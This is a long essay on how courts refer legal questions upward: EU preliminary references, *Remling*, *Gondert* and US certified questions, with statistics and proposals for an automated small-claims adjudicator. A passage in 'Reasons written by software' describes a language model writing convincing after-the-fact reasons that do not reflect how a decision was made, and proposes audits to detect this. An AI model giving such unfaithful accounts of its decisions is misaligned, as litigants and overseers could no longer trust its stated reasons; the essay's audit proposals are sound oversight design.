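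In *KUBERA, trgovanje s hrano in pijačo, d.o.o. v Republika Slovenija* (2024), the Court of Justice held that before a supreme court refuses leave to appeal, it must check whether it has a duty to refer, and must say which exception applies if it does not refer. Advocate General Emiliou had proposed a narrower duty, owed only to parties who expressly asked for a reference and showed that the EU rule had more than one plausible reading.

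The Slovenian judges explained their refusal to refer in that case by saying the answer was obvious. But they also held that the duty to refer arises only if a party has proposed a question, which Fajdiga thinks contradicts the Court of Justice's ruling. He has some sympathy for them, because the Court had assured them that the extra check would be no more detailed than the one they already made. But a filter for important cases selects questions that matter to the whole legal system, so it misses many open questions of EU law.

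### Nine thousand short answers

*Remling* began when a Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children applied for a residence permit in the Netherlands. The authorities refused because he already had a permit in Spain. He lost in the district court and appealed to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. He argued that Dutch courts disagreed about who had to prove what in such cases, and asked the Council to refer the question.

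The Council of State thought that existing rulings already answered the question. It planned to dismiss the appeal in a few lines of standard text, stating that the appeal fails and that no further reasons are necessary, as Dutch law allows in immigration cases. Between 2020 and 2023, the chamber that hears these cases gave summary reasons in 85% of its 11,047 judgments on the merits.

The Dutch judges argued that explaining every refusal to refer would take too much time. They said that parties often asked for references, sometimes without giving reasons. They also said that they always examined an appeal in full, even if the short text did not show it, which may well be true but which nobody outside the court could check.

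On 24 March 2026, a Grand Chamber of 13 judges at the Court of Justice of the EU rejected this practice. A court of last instance must set out "specifically and concretely" why an exception applies to the case before it. This duty applies even if no party asked for a reference, as long as one of them relied on EU law or the national court has the power or the obligation to raise the EU rule itself.

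The Court made some allowance for the workload by letting the reasons vary in length. A sentence or two will usually do if the question is irrelevant. If the Court has already answered a materially identical question, the judges can simply cite that ruling. They may have to write more if the earlier cases were only similar, and generally must if they rely on the answer being obvious. They can also adopt a lower court's reasons, but only if that court explained why an exception applied.

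The man's lawyer told Courthouse News (*EU court raises the bar for avoiding referrals*) that this was "a wonderful ruling" and thought it would end standardized reasoning that ignores the details of a case. *The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* gives a less hopeful assessment, because the Court never specified how much detail is enough. It predicts that supreme courts will explain their refusals better without referring many more questions.

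### A duty that depends on being asked

The European Court of Human Rights had adopted a narrower rule three months earlier, in *Case of Gondert v. Germany* (2025). Heinz-Günter Gondert, a retired partner in the German office of a British law firm, received pension payments for three years, while younger partners were entitled to five. He sued for age discrimination and claimed at least £552,000. After winning at first instance and losing on appeal, he asked Germany's Federal Court of Justice to refer four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The German court refused him leave to appeal and said only that it had "also examined" whether it had to make a reference.

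The Strasbourg judges found the proceedings unfair because Gondert could not tell which exception the German court had applied. The German government said that his questions had been irrelevant, but nothing in the decision showed that this was the reason. The judges accepted that supreme courts were under strain and that a refusal of leave could be brief, but they still required it to name the exception.

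Under the human rights convention, however, a court owes this explanation only to a party who has asked for a reference and argued precisely why it is necessary. Two weeks before *Gondert*, the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint against Germany in *De Simone* because the applicant had made no such request. A general complaint that national law conflicts with EU law isn't enough, according to *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal*, a summary by the court's registry.

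The two courts differ because they require reasons for different purposes. In Strasbourg, reasons are meant to show a party that the judges listened, so a party who never asked for a reference cannot expect them. In Luxembourg, the purpose is to protect the uniform interpretation of EU law, and a failure to refer harms that uniformity just as much when no party asked for a reference. Nilsson criticizes the Strasbourg approach for leaving gaps. For example, the Convention does not protect public authorities, although they are the third most common type of party to seek references in Swedish courts.

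An automated adjudicator should follow *Remling* on this point. Very few people claiming back part of 400 euros know they could ask for a reference to Luxembourg, let alone argue precisely why it is necessary, so under the *Gondert* rule the system would almost never have to explain to them why it did not refer.

### What happens after a wrongful refusal

A litigant cannot appeal to the Court of Justice against a refusal to refer. The remaining remedies are slow and rarely succeed.

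One way to check a decision not to refer is to sue the state for damages. In *Köbler* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a member state can be liable when its court of last instance breaches EU law, if the rule breached was intended to give rights to individuals, the breach was sufficiently serious, and it directly caused the loss. Köbler, an Austrian professor, lost because the Austrian court's mistake was not obvious enough.

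Two judgments of September 2026 show how hard these conditions are to meet. *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, describes a Romanian farmer who claimed agricultural aid for 264.71 hectares when officials thought only 180.62 qualified. A Bucharest court refused to refer his case in 2012. The Court of Justice held that a failure to refer can never by itself make the state liable. The farmer also needed a rule that gave him rights, but the rule on measuring land existed only to protect the EU's money.

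The other judgment continued the *Ferreira da Silva* dispute, which began when the airline Air Atlantis dismissed its staff in 1993. Portugal's Supreme Court refused to refer their case in 2009, and in 2015 the Court of Justice held that it should have done so. Portuguese courts still rejected the workers' claim for damages. In 2026 the Court of Justice strongly suggested that the breach was serious enough for damages, partly because the Supreme Court must have known that a reference on its approach was already pending. The Portuguese judges must still decide whether it was serious enough and whether it caused the workers' loss.

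The European Commission can also bring infringement proceedings against a state over a court's failure to refer. In *Commission v France* (2018), the Court of Justice found for the first time that such a failure had broken EU law, according to *A Dialogue of Unequals* (2019). The Conseil d'État had refused to send a second reference in a tax dispute. Hilpold counts only one more such case, against the United Kingdom in 2024 (*When National Courts Say No*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Commission either rarely learns of wrongful refusals or rarely considers them worth a lawsuit.

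The third remedy is a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Since 2014 the Strasbourg court has found violations in at least eight cases where national courts did not explain their refusal to refer, but it cannot order a reference. Gondert received €3,000 plus €2,000 for costs, but none of the pension money. The Strasbourg court also does not examine whether a national court understood EU law correctly, so a well-written paragraph that names the wrong exception would probably satisfy it. Hilpold worries that *Gondert* will become a model for "better-worded refusals", and Fajdiga concludes that the duty to give reasons works mainly by encouraging judges to think carefully.

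An American federal judge has no comparable duty to explain why she made an Erie guess instead of certifying the question. Her opinion will normally show that she was predicting state law, which gives readers more than the Dutch formula did. But if she mistakes an open question for a settled one, her opinion will contain no prediction and nothing to warn readers that the question was open.

### Who sends questions

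Referrals are the easiest thing to count. Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* reports 580 new requests for 2025, plus 65 that the Court of Justice passed to the General Court. The rates in the table use rounded population figures.

| Country | Requests in 2025 | Requests per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 110 | 1.9 |
| Poland | 63 | 1.7 |
| Germany | 61 | 0.7 |
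| Austria | 47 | 5.1 |
| Bulgaria | 42 | 6.5 |
| France | 17 | 0.2 |

Germany's figure leaves out more than 20 requests that went to the General Court, mostly about value added tax and air passengers. Including them would raise its rate to about one per million, still far below Austria's.

Some of the differences come from waves of litigation. Italian courts sent half of their requests in February 2025. Many concerned what makes a country a "safe country of origin" for asylum seekers, after large numbers of people challenged their removal from Italy. More than half of the Polish requests concerned unfair contract terms or consumer credit. Poland's total was its highest since it joined the EU in 2004, while France's was among its lowest in 20 years.

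Lawyers also affect which questions reach Luxembourg. In *The Ghostwriters* (2022), the political scientist Tommaso Pavone argues that many national judges were reluctant to use EU law and that a small group of determined lawyers pushed them to use it. These lawyers looked for clients with suitable disputes and sometimes drafted the references that judges sent under their own names. If Pavone is right, the number of references a country sends depends partly on whether it has such lawyers and where they work. A system that handles small claims without lawyers would have nobody to do this work.

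The counts don't measure how many questions courts should have sent. France's 17 requests could mean that French cases raised few open questions, that French judges answered them correctly themselves, or that they missed them. The number of requests also isn't the number of legal issues, since dozens of Italian judges may have asked nearly the same question. Likewise, if the operator of an automated adjudicator announced that the system had referred 40 questions last year, the figure would mean little without an estimate of how many it had missed.

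### Reasons written by software

The Dutch judges objected mainly to the time that explanations would take, and software could save most of that time. A language model could write a page of reasons for each of the 9,400 summary judgments far faster than any court. But if every page were the same except for the name, the parties would learn as little as they did from the Dutch formula.

More seriously, the reasons may not describe how the system made its decision. Suppose one program decides the vacuum cleaner claim and a language model then explains the result. The model can write a convincing explanation whether or not the decision was sound. Human judges also sometimes justify a decision after making it, but a judge who struggles to write the reasons may change her mind. A program that writes the reasons after the result is fixed can't change the result.

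The system should therefore complete its reasons first, and should be unable to issue a judgment until they pass some basic checks. What it records could depend on the exception:

- For an irrelevant question, it could store the outcome under each possible answer, so that a clerk can run the comparison again.
- For a question already answered, it could cite the ruling and list the differences between that case and the present one.
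- For an obvious answer, it could set out the best competing reading and explain why it fails.

An auditor could also test whether the system's stated reason for not referring a question affected its decision, which nobody can do with a judge. If the stated reason is that a 2008 ruling settles the question, the auditor can remove that ruling from the system's sources and run the claim again. If the system still decides the claim without a referral and with the same confidence, the ruling probably wasn't why it didn't refer the question.

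Even if the system honestly explains why it did not refer a case, its reasons cover only the questions it noticed. If it mistakes a new question for a settled one, it will cite old cases in its record, and someone who reads only that record will have no reason to doubt it.

### An audit by random sample

Human judges would have to read some of the files that the system decided without a referral to find the questions it missed. They should sample from all of those files, including the ones in which the system identified no legal issue. No court seems to audit its non-referrals like this, so this design is a suggestion. The nearest example is the audit of 188 default judgments in Los Angeles, which checked for defects in the evidence and the sums awarded.

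Suppose that a system decides 10,000 claims a year without a referral, and that a share *m* of them contains an open question of law that it missed. Judges read *k* files chosen at random. If they recognize every missed question they see, their chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − m)^k

The table gives the results for three sample sizes.

| Share of files with a missed question | 100 files read | 300 files read | 1,000 files read |
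|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

Reading 300 files at 20 minutes each would take the judges 100 hours. If they found no missed questions, they could be about 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1%, but almost 100 of the year's claims could still contain a missed question. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 files, which would take 1,000 hours.

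If they found six missed questions in 300 files, the best estimate would be a rate of 2%, or 200 claims a year. With a sample of that size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430, but any figure in that range would justify an investigation.

A random sample is best at finding questions that affect many people. If 200 of the 10,000 claims involve a feature that a seller removed by software update, a sample of 300 will almost certainly include one of them. If only three do, the chance is about 9%. A 9% chance is acceptable for vacuum cleaners, because a question that affects three buyers can usually wait, but not for evictions. The judges should therefore read a much larger share of the files in which someone could lose a home, or all of them if there are few.

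They could also choose extra files that look suspicious, such as those in which several models disagreed or the newest cited authority was decades old. These should supplement the random sample, not replace it, because the system may already use the same warning signs to decide what to refer, and the questions it misses will often be the ones that show none of them.

The judges will miss some questions as well. If 1% of files contain an open question and the judges recognize only 70% of those questions, their chance of finding at least one in 300 files falls from 95% to 88%. The court could measure how many they miss by adding unmarked test files on questions that a higher court has since answered, with the answer removed. The judges should also read each file before they see the system's reasons. Otherwise, they would start from its conclusion that the law was settled and might approve it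 with little scrutiny.

The audit should happen before the system issues its judgments. In Europe, a question found after judgment could not be referred until another buyer brought the same complaint. Holding back 300 claims for a few weeks would inconvenience those claimants but keep their cases open. If the judges found a missed question, the system could also stop deciding other claims that raised it.

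## How long answers take, and how many questions a court can answer

An audit would delay files by a few weeks, but a referral can delay them by more than a year. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice took 16.9 months on average to deal with a preliminary reference, according to Gaudissart, compared with 17.2 months in 2024. The average has changed by less than a month since 2021. It excludes the time a national court spends establishing the facts and drafting the request, and the time it then needs to give judgment.

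The Court of Justice started 2025 with 753 references pending. During the year it received 580 more, not counting 65 that it passed to the General Court, and closed 561, which left 772 pending. At that pace, it would need about sixteen and a half months to clear them even if no new ones arrived. Much of the wait seems to come before a case is assigned to a chamber, the panel of judges that decides it. Gaudissart's tables show that 841 of the 1,322 cases of all kinds pending at the end of the year had not yet been assigned to one.

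The Court gives fewer answers than the number of cases it closes. It joins similar cases, which reduces the 561 closed cases to 458. It ended 76 of those without a ruling, for example by removing them from the register. That leaves at most 382 separate answers in a year from a court with 27 judges and 11 Advocates General.

### Faster procedures

*Urgent preliminary ruling procedure and expedited procedure* (2024), published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes two ways to speed up a reference. The expedited procedure, which dates from 2000, is available in any area of EU law. The referring court asks for it, and the Court's President decides whether to grant it. The urgent procedure, added in 2008, covers only the "area of freedom, security and justice", which includes asylum, borders, and cross-border family and criminal cases. A special chamber decides whether to use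 it and gives no reasons.

Under both procedures, the Court can shorten the deadlines for written arguments and rule without an Advocate General's submission. In the urgent procedure, it can also limit who may submit arguments and, in extreme cases, skip the written stage.

The Court uses these procedures mainly where waiting would do harm, such as when a child is losing contact with a parent. In a German case from 2014, a man had been sentenced to prison for selling unsafe medicines. The products were herbal mixtures containing synthetic cannabinoids, and the Court had to decide whether they were medicines. If they weren't, his detention was wrongful. The urgent procedure did not cover the law on medicines, so the Court's President expedited the case on his own initiative.

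In 2025 national courts and others requested one of the two procedures in 88 cases, a tenth of new cases of every kind, but few such requests succeed.

| Procedure | Average duration in 2025 | Granted, 2021–25 | Refused, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 3.4 months | 28 | 67 |
| Expedited | 7.4 months | 15 | 159 |

Another 76 requests lapsed, mostly because the case ended before anyone ruled on them. (The expedited figures include a few cases that were not references.)

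A long queue of claims might also be an argument for a faster ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the President of the Court of 12 June 2024* considered, among other circumstances, the large number of cases on hold until the Court ruled. A system with thousands of vacuum cleaner claims on hold could make the same argument, but it should not count on succeeding, because only 15 requests for speed succeeded in five years.

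The Court can also save time by answering with a reasoned order instead of a full judgment. It may do this on grounds that closely resemble the CILFIT exceptions for questions that are already answered or have an obvious answer. Such orders, together with those rejecting inadmissible requests, closed 12% of preliminary cases in 2025. Some of these orders probably answered questions the national judge could have decided alone.

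The court also saves time by leaving out the Advocate General's Opinion when a case raises no new point of law. Across all kinds of case, the share of closed cases with an Opinion fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2025. Gaudissart attributes the fall mainly to a lack of new points of law.

### Moving questions to a second court

The 2024 reform assigned more judges to preliminary references without shortening the work. National courts still send every request to the Court of Justice, which checks whether the request falls wholly within one of the six areas transferred to the General Court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Annual Report 2025* records that 65 of the 74 requests checked in 2025 went to the General Court, where two specialist chambers now handle them.

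The reform transferred about a tenth of the year's 645 requests away from the Court of Justice, fewer than the EU institutions had expected when they proposed it. The 580 requests that stayed were still the Court's highest number in five years, so the transfer absorbed some growth but did not shorten the queue.

The General Court looks much faster so far. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court*, references to the General Court took 6.2 months on average in 2025. But that average covers only 16 cases, and some were short because the referring court quickly withdrew its question. The five that ended in a judgment averaged 10.9 months, and none of them had a hearing or an Opinion.

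Even 10.9 months is probably too low as a forecast. By the end of 2025, the General Court had received 84 references and closed 17. It had been doing this work for only 15 months, so it could not yet have closed a case that takes 17 months. The 67 references still open will raise the average if they take longer.

The transferred areas include claims that an automated adjudicator might handle early, such as compensation for a cancelled flight, which is a small, standard sum under a rule with well-known exceptions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) counts 18 references about air passengers and other travelers among the 65. According to the tables in its *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026), the General Court closed eight such cases that year, all by order, so none produced a judgment that a system could apply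 to later claims.

### How long state courts take

American state courts are not much quicker. The Federal Judicial Center's 2020 study examined 220 occasions when certification came up in three federal circuits between 2010 and 2018. The figures in the table are medians.

| Circuit | Certification to state court's opinion | Whole appeal, question certified | Whole appeal, certification denied |
|---|---|---|---|
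| Ninth | 508 days | 1,097 days | 516 days |
| Third | 380 days | 816 days | 368 days |
| Sixth | 425 days | 769 days | 434 days |

(The study's executive summary gives the Sixth Circuit's wait after certification as more than two years. That conflicts with the 425 days in the body of the report, and may be a confusion with the length of the whole appeal.)

The Ninth Circuit's 508 days, or 16.7 months, is almost the same as the EU Court's average, even though a state supreme court does not have to translate the question into two dozen languages or invite 27 governments to comment. Translation may slow the EU Court down, but a machine's operator should not assume that a court working in one language would answer in a few weeks.

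Appeals with a certified question lasted roughly twice as long as those in which the judges denied certification. The gap, which ranges from 335 days in the Sixth Circuit to 581 in the Ninth, reflects both the wait for an answer and the difficulty of the cases. Judges certify questions that they find close and important, whereas the denials include requests that had little chance. An appeal with a close and important question would probably need longer briefs, more argument and a longer opinion even without certification.

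The Ninth Circuit's figures are especially hard to compare because they depend on what clerks enter in the docket, the court's running record of each case. As with the certification rates, the count omits unrecorded denials. The recorded denials, and their median of 516 days, may therefore be unusual.

### A thousand questions a year

Suppose an automated adjudicator decides one million claims a year and refers one in every thousand to a human court. That would be 1,000 questions a year, 55% more than all the courts of the EU sent to the Court of Justice in 2025. If the human court closed 561 a year, as the Court of Justice did, 439 would be pending after the first year and 2,195 after the fifth. A question that arrived then would wait almost four years before the court reached it.

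More judges would help, but many would be needed. The Court of Justice closed 774 cases of all kinds in 2025, about 29 for each of its 27 judges. At that rate, 1,000 questions would require about 35 judges working full-time for a year.

The rate of one in a thousand is invented, and the number of questions depends directly on it. At one in ten thousand, the same system would send 100 questions a year, which a small panel could manage. A system that handled only the 30,000 debt-collection requests in Los Angeles would send 30 a year even at one in a thousand.

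A single question can also delay many claimants. If 200 new claims a month depend on whether a seller may remove a feature by software update, and the system stays them all, 3,380 claims will be on hold after a wait of 16.9 months.

| If the answer takes as long as | Months | Claims on hold when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| An urgent reference | 3.4 | 680 |
| An expedited reference | 7.4 | 1,480 |
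| A General Court judgment | 10.9 | 2,180 |
| A certified question in the Third Circuit | 12.5 | about 2,500 |
| An average reference to the Court of Justice | 16.9 | 3,380 |

The first buyer waits the full 16.9 months and the last hardly waits at all, so the average wait is about eight and a half months. Together, the 3,380 buyers would wait nearly 2,400 years. At €50 per held claim, the figure used to illustrate the referral threshold, the delay would cost €169,000.

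Official averages can hide long waits shared by many claimants. In December 2025, the General Court closed 404 almost identical cases about the pensions of former members of the European Parliament, which had been pending for more than two years. The court's proceedings that year took 16.0 months on average if the 404 count as one case, and 18.9 months if they count separately. The operator of an automated adjudicator should publish the wait per claimant as well as the wait per question, since the first can be much longer.

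### Grouping claims behind a lead case

The obvious way to avoid overloading the human court is to send it one claim and hold the others. The General Court disposed of its 404 pension cases with a single judgment, and in 2025 the Court of Justice did something similar with a wave of Italian references about asylum.

EU law lets a state use a faster procedure for asylum seekers from a "safe country of origin". In October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in *CV* that a state could not call a country safe while making an exception for part of its territory. The ruling did not settle whether a state could make an exception for groups of people, such as political dissidents. Italy, which had one of the EU's longest lists of safe countries, thought states could.

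The lead case concerned two Bangladeshi men whom the Italian authorities had rescued at sea and taken to a detention center in Albania. The authorities rejected their asylum claims because Italian law listed Bangladesh as a safe country, and the men went to court in Rome. The Rome judges referred four questions. Other Italian courts referred the same issues, bringing the total to about sixty references (Favilli and Marin, *Alace and Canpelli*, 2025).

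On 29 November 2024, the President of the Court of Justice joined the two men's cases and expedited them, partly to prevent conflicting decisions, according to Giustizia Insieme's *La Corte di giustizia sulla nozione di “paese sicuro”* (2025). The Court suspended the other references. It gave judgment on 1 August 2025, less than a year after the Rome court had asked, as Žeravčić (2025) notes in *One Step Forward, Three Steps Back?*

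The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that a state may list safe countries in a statute, but judges must be able to review the list, and both they and the applicant must have access to the sources behind it (*International protection*, 2025). It also held that, under the directive then in force, a state could not list a country that failed to protect some categories of people. The ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue, so Favilli and Marin expected the Court to close the suspended references quickly.

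The grouping happened late, after dozens of judges had each written a request. The February 2025 rush of Italian references came more than two months after the President had expedited the Rome cases, and many of them probably raised nothing new. An automated adjudicator could avoid this duplication because it would have access to all its own files at once and could send one request while holding the other cases.

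The machine's referrals would also overlap more than those of human judges, because a machine that handles bulk claims will meet the same contract clause repeatedly. Joining similar cases reduced the Court of Justice's number of closed references by only 18% in 2025. If ten of the machine's referrals shared each question on average, the 1,000 questions would fall to 100.

Grouping claims does not shorten the wait for the people in the group, and most of them lose the chance to argue their own side. Only the parties to the referred case, governments and EU institutions can make submissions to the Court of Justice, so a buyer whose claim is on hold depends on another buyer's lawyer. The system could reduce this problem by choosing two or three lead cases that differ in ways that might matter, such as one in which the buyer clicked "accept" on the update and one in which the vacuum cleaner installed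 it overnight.

The system also has to put the right claims in the group. If 5% of the 3,380 files raise some other issue, 169 people will wait for an answer that does not concern them. The system should therefore tell each claimant, in a sentence or two, which question is holding up the case, and let either side raise an objection with a human officer.

The law can also change during a long wait, or soon after it. A new EU regulation, due to apply from 12 June 2026 at the latest, allows states to make exceptions for clearly identifiable groups when they list a country as safe. If the Rome cases had taken the average 16.9 months from November 2024, the answer would have come in about April 2026, roughly two months before that date. It would still have governed the older cases, but hardly any new ones.

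### Deciding now and reopening later

Claimants would wait less if the system decided each claim on its best reading of the law, told both sides that a question was pending, and reopened the case if the court's answer contradicted that reading. Federal judges already rule on their best reading of state law when they make an Erie guess. They have no general duty to reopen the case if the guess proves wrong, so a litigant's loss usually stands even when a wrong guess caused it.

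Some Italian judges also decided cases without waiting for Luxembourg. Soon after *CV*, the Rome court set the Italian rules aside without referring a question, and it began making references only after the government had rewritten the rules as a statute. Some judges elsewhere went on deciding for themselves because they found *CV* clear enough. The Court of Cassation postponed a related case until the Court of Justice answered. While it waited, it published its view that a state could exclude groups, but the Court of Justice then held the opposite.

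If two automated systems had each adopted one of those readings, one would have decided the point correctly in every file and the other in none. If there is a 30% chance that the court disagrees with a system's reading, the expected number of wrong decisions among 3,380 is about 1,000. The actual number will be close to zero or close to 3,380, so the operator has to be ready to reopen every decision.

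Reopening should also be automatic. A right to apply for it would help few defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases, since most do not respond even to the original claim. National rules on reopening final judgments vary, so a statute could label these decisions provisional from the start.

How easily a provisional decision can be reversed also depends on which side it favours. Suppose each buyer claims €100. If the system rejects the claims and the Court later sides with the buyers, the seller owes them €338,000 in total, which they can collect unless the seller has gone bankrupt. If the system grants the claims and the Court later sides with the seller, the seller has to recover €100 from each of 3,380 households, many of which will have spent it. The system could instead make the seller deposit the money until the Court answers. The buyers would still wait, but they would no longer bear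 the risk of the seller going bankrupt.

A deposit cannot reverse a deportation, and money is a poor substitute for a home that someone else now lives in. Claims like these should either stay on hold, under an order that keeps things as they are, or go straight to a judge. In Europe, the system would also have to leave the lead case undecided.

### Rationing questions

If there are still too many questions after grouping, the human court could set a limit, say 100 a year. The system would rank its open questions by the expected harm from getting them wrong, using the same figures as its referral threshold. If it had 1,000 open questions, it would send the top 100 and decide the other 900 itself.

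The Court of Justice has to answer every admissible question, so it instead chooses which to answer sooner, putting a case about a prisoner or a separated child ahead of a company's customs dispute. *Remling* also suggests that a limit on questions would be unlawful for a European court of last instance, since workload did not excuse the Dutch judges even from giving reasons. An American designer would have more freedom, since federal judges may decline to certify a question and state judges may decline to answer it.

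A published limit does have the advantage of making rationing more visible than a long queue does. A court that accepts 1,000 questions and answers 561 is also rationing, but by making people wait until some settle or give up. With a published limit, the legislature can see that 900 open questions went to a machine last year and decide whether to pay for more judges.

A limit disadvantages people with unusual cases. If the court always ranks questions by how many people they affect, a question that affects 5,000 buyers will outrank one that affects six, and no judge will ever look at the smaller one. The court could reserve 10 of its 100 places for a random draw from the other 910 questions. Each would have only about a 1% chance of selection, but after a few years the answers would give the court some idea of how often the machine misreads the law in rare cases.

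## Whether questions are accepted and answers applied

Uptake of a referred question requires the answering court to accept it, the referring court to apply the answer in its case, and judges to apply the answer in later cases that raise the same point.

Unlike the Court of Justice, a state supreme court may refuse even a question that meets every condition in its own state's rules. State courts accept most certified questions (80%, 87% and 60% in the three circuits that the Federal Judicial Center studied), but a few states refuse often.

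### The states that refused most often

Breland studied the supreme courts of Ohio, Nevada and Alabama, which refused more requests than any others between January 2000 and June 2023. Ohio's and Nevada's courts each refused 38% of requests in whole or in part, and Alabama's refused 35%.

| | Ohio | Nevada | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 84 | 77 | 79 |
| Refused in full | 26 | 20 | 23 |
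| Refused in part | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Full refusals without reasons | 22 | 0 | 17 |
| Refusals to federal appeals courts | 3 of 12 | 2 of 18 | 9 of 21 |
| Refusals to federal trial courts | 25 of 63 | 20 of 41 | 17 of 52 |

Ohio and Nevada refused questions from trial courts more often than questions from appeals courts, and Alabama did the reverse. If lower rank made refusal more likely, a machine would be at a disadvantage, since it would presumably rank below any trial judge. But the numbers are small. Two more refusals to appeals courts in Ohio, or two fewer in Alabama, would have eliminated the difference in that state.

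Nevada's gap is wider, but eleven of its refusals came after its judges had answered the same question in another case. If all eleven requests came from trial courts, as seems likely for disputes over foreclosed homes, Nevada refused 9 of the other 30 trial-court requests, or 30%, still well above the 11% for appeals courts.

Breland's explanation concerns timing more than rank. Trial courts often ask before anyone has settled the facts, when it is hard to tell whether the answer will matter. A machine that first established the facts and checked that the answer could change the result would send a question more like an appeals court's. This is an inference, since no state court seems to have received a question from a machine, and judges might distrust such a question for other reasons. A human judge's signature on the request would probably help.

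The subject of a question is a poor guide to whether a court will accept it. Ohio refused 55% of requests about insurance and 17% of those about property, while Alabama refused 13% of insurance requests and 67% of property requests. A program trained on one state's refusals would predict another's badly.

### Why they refused

Breland found five recurring reasons in the refusals that came with an explanation:

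- **A new precedent.** The state court had answered the question in another case while the request was pending.
- **A missing first step.** A federal court asked Ohio about the time limit for suing over "negligent misidentification", and the state judges replied that Ohio recognizes no such claim.
- **Bad timing.** Nevada's judges declined to rule on a piece of evidence before a retrial, because their answer might make no difference to the result.
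- **Missing facts or arguments.** A request asked how a Nevada doctrine applied to trusts without describing the trusts.
- **The wrong law.** The answer depended on federal law, over which a state court has no authority.

Software could catch some of these problems before sending a question and keep checking afterwards. Nevada's court once left a request pending for nine months after it had answered the same question in another case. A system that searched the court's new decisions every night could have withdrawn the request the next day and applied the answer.

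In a Nevada dispute over a homeowners' association's lien, a missed deadline left a certified question unanswered. Nevada's supreme court accepted the question, then gave the federal trial court sixty days to clarify how a federal debt-collection law might affect it. Nobody replied, so the supreme court declined the question. The federal judge eventually followed a Ninth Circuit prediction of state law on the same issue. Five months later, Nevada's supreme court rejected that prediction in another case, but the parties remained bound by the federal decision.

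### The Tennessee damages cap

*Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance* shows what can happen when a court refuses a certified question. A federal jury in Tennessee awarded the plaintiff $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. The insurer asked the judge to cut the award to $700,000 under a state statute that capped such damages. The plaintiff replied that the cap violated Tennessee's constitution. The judge found no controlling state authority and certified the question in 2015.

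The Tennessee Supreme Court declined to answer the request after seven months, though it suggested that the Sixth Circuit could ask again on appeal. The Sixth Circuit did not ask, and one of its judges later suggested that the first refusal had discouraged the court from doing so. In December 2018, the Sixth Circuit made an Erie guess and held the cap unconstitutional.

In 2020 Tennessee's supreme court decided *McClay v. Airport Management Services*, which, as the Federalist Society notes, concerned a different cap on damages. In a footnote, the court called *Lindenberg* unpersuasive and not binding, but it still did not rule on the punitive damages cap itself. When Breland published her study in 2024, state courts in Tennessee were applying that cap and federal courts there were not. Two plaintiffs with the same $3 million verdict could receive awards that differed by $2.3 million because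 one sued in state court and the other in federal court, which is the kind of inconsistency *Erie* was supposed to prevent.

Refusals also discourage courts from referring later questions. The Sixth Circuit complained in 1979 that certification was "worse than useless" if state courts were going to turn its requests down. Training could have a similar effect on a machine. If its designers scored every refused question as a mistake, it would learn to stop referring questions, even when the law was unsettled. They should score each question on whether existing authority settled the point, and treat a refusal as a separate event.

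### Making refusals rarer

Breland proposes four changes to the Uniform Act:

- The state court would normally have to accept a question if it came from a federal appeals court, or if it was new and no similar case was already pending there.
- It would have to explain a refusal at least briefly, and name any precedent it relied on.
- It would have a deadline for accepting or refusing. South Carolina already allows 45 days. Wyoming allows 30, after which the request counts as refused.
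- It could ask the federal court to correct a defective request within a short period, perhaps 14 days.

Reasons, deadlines and corrections would be useful to a machine. If the state court named a precedent, the system could apply it to every claim on hold. A deadline matters more for bulk claims than for a single lawsuit. With 200 new claims a month, a seven-month wait that ended without an answer, as Tennessee's did, would leave 1,400 claims on hold. A 45-day limit would keep the number to about 300.

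The presumption of acceptance is riskier. Breland would let the state court refuse questions in the interest of justice, because the power to refuse helps judges control their workload and avoid giving abstract advice. A court that received 1,000 new questions a year from one machine would either use that exception constantly or fall years behind. It would be safer to limit the presumption to questions that a human judge had reviewed and adopted.

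### Whether the referring court follows the answer

A state court's answer to a certified question binds the federal court and the parties. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in *Milch-, Fett- und Eierkontor* (1969) that its interpretation binds the court that asked for it, although that court may ask again if still in doubt. But Squintani and Kalisvaart (2020) point out in *Environmental Democracy and Judicial Cooperation in Environmental Matters* that the national court does not have to report its final judgment to the Court of Justice. Researchers have to find these judgments themselves.

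Older studies put national courts' compliance with the answers they received at 90% to 92%. In 2003, the political scientist Stacy Nyikos described a "habit of obedience" among these courts. She also listed ways some courts avoided an unwelcome answer, such as applying only part of it or reinterpreting the facts so that it no longer fitted.

Krommendijk (2021), in *National Courts and Preliminary References to the Court of Justice*, studied the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Ireland, whose courts made 219 references between 2013 and 2016. He compared the rulings with the national judgments that followed and drew on 88 interviews, mostly with judges. He found no referring court that had ruled against the Court's interpretation. Some judges applied answers they disliked. In one British case, Lord Walker wrote that his court had to follow the ruling "even if some of us do not fully understand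 its reasoning".

However, the evidence of near-total compliance has large gaps, because it covers only the cases that left a record. Krommendijk found only one written judgment from the UK's Court of Appeal after 18 rulings from the EU Court of Justice, and another researcher found follow-up judgments in 26 of 113 British cases. The parties often agreed on the result after reading the ruling, which suggests that it was clear but leaves little to check. Squintani and Kalisvaart report that Italian and Belgian courts mostly cooperated fully in environmental cases, but they could not locate most of the national judgments.

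National courts rarely defy the Court of Justice openly, but it does happen. Germany's Constitutional Court declared in 2020 that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in *Weiss*. Sweden's Supreme Court declined to follow a ruling on fines over greenhouse gas emissions. It reasoned that a national court may disregard an interpretation that seriously and unequivocally breaches the European Convention on Human Rights.

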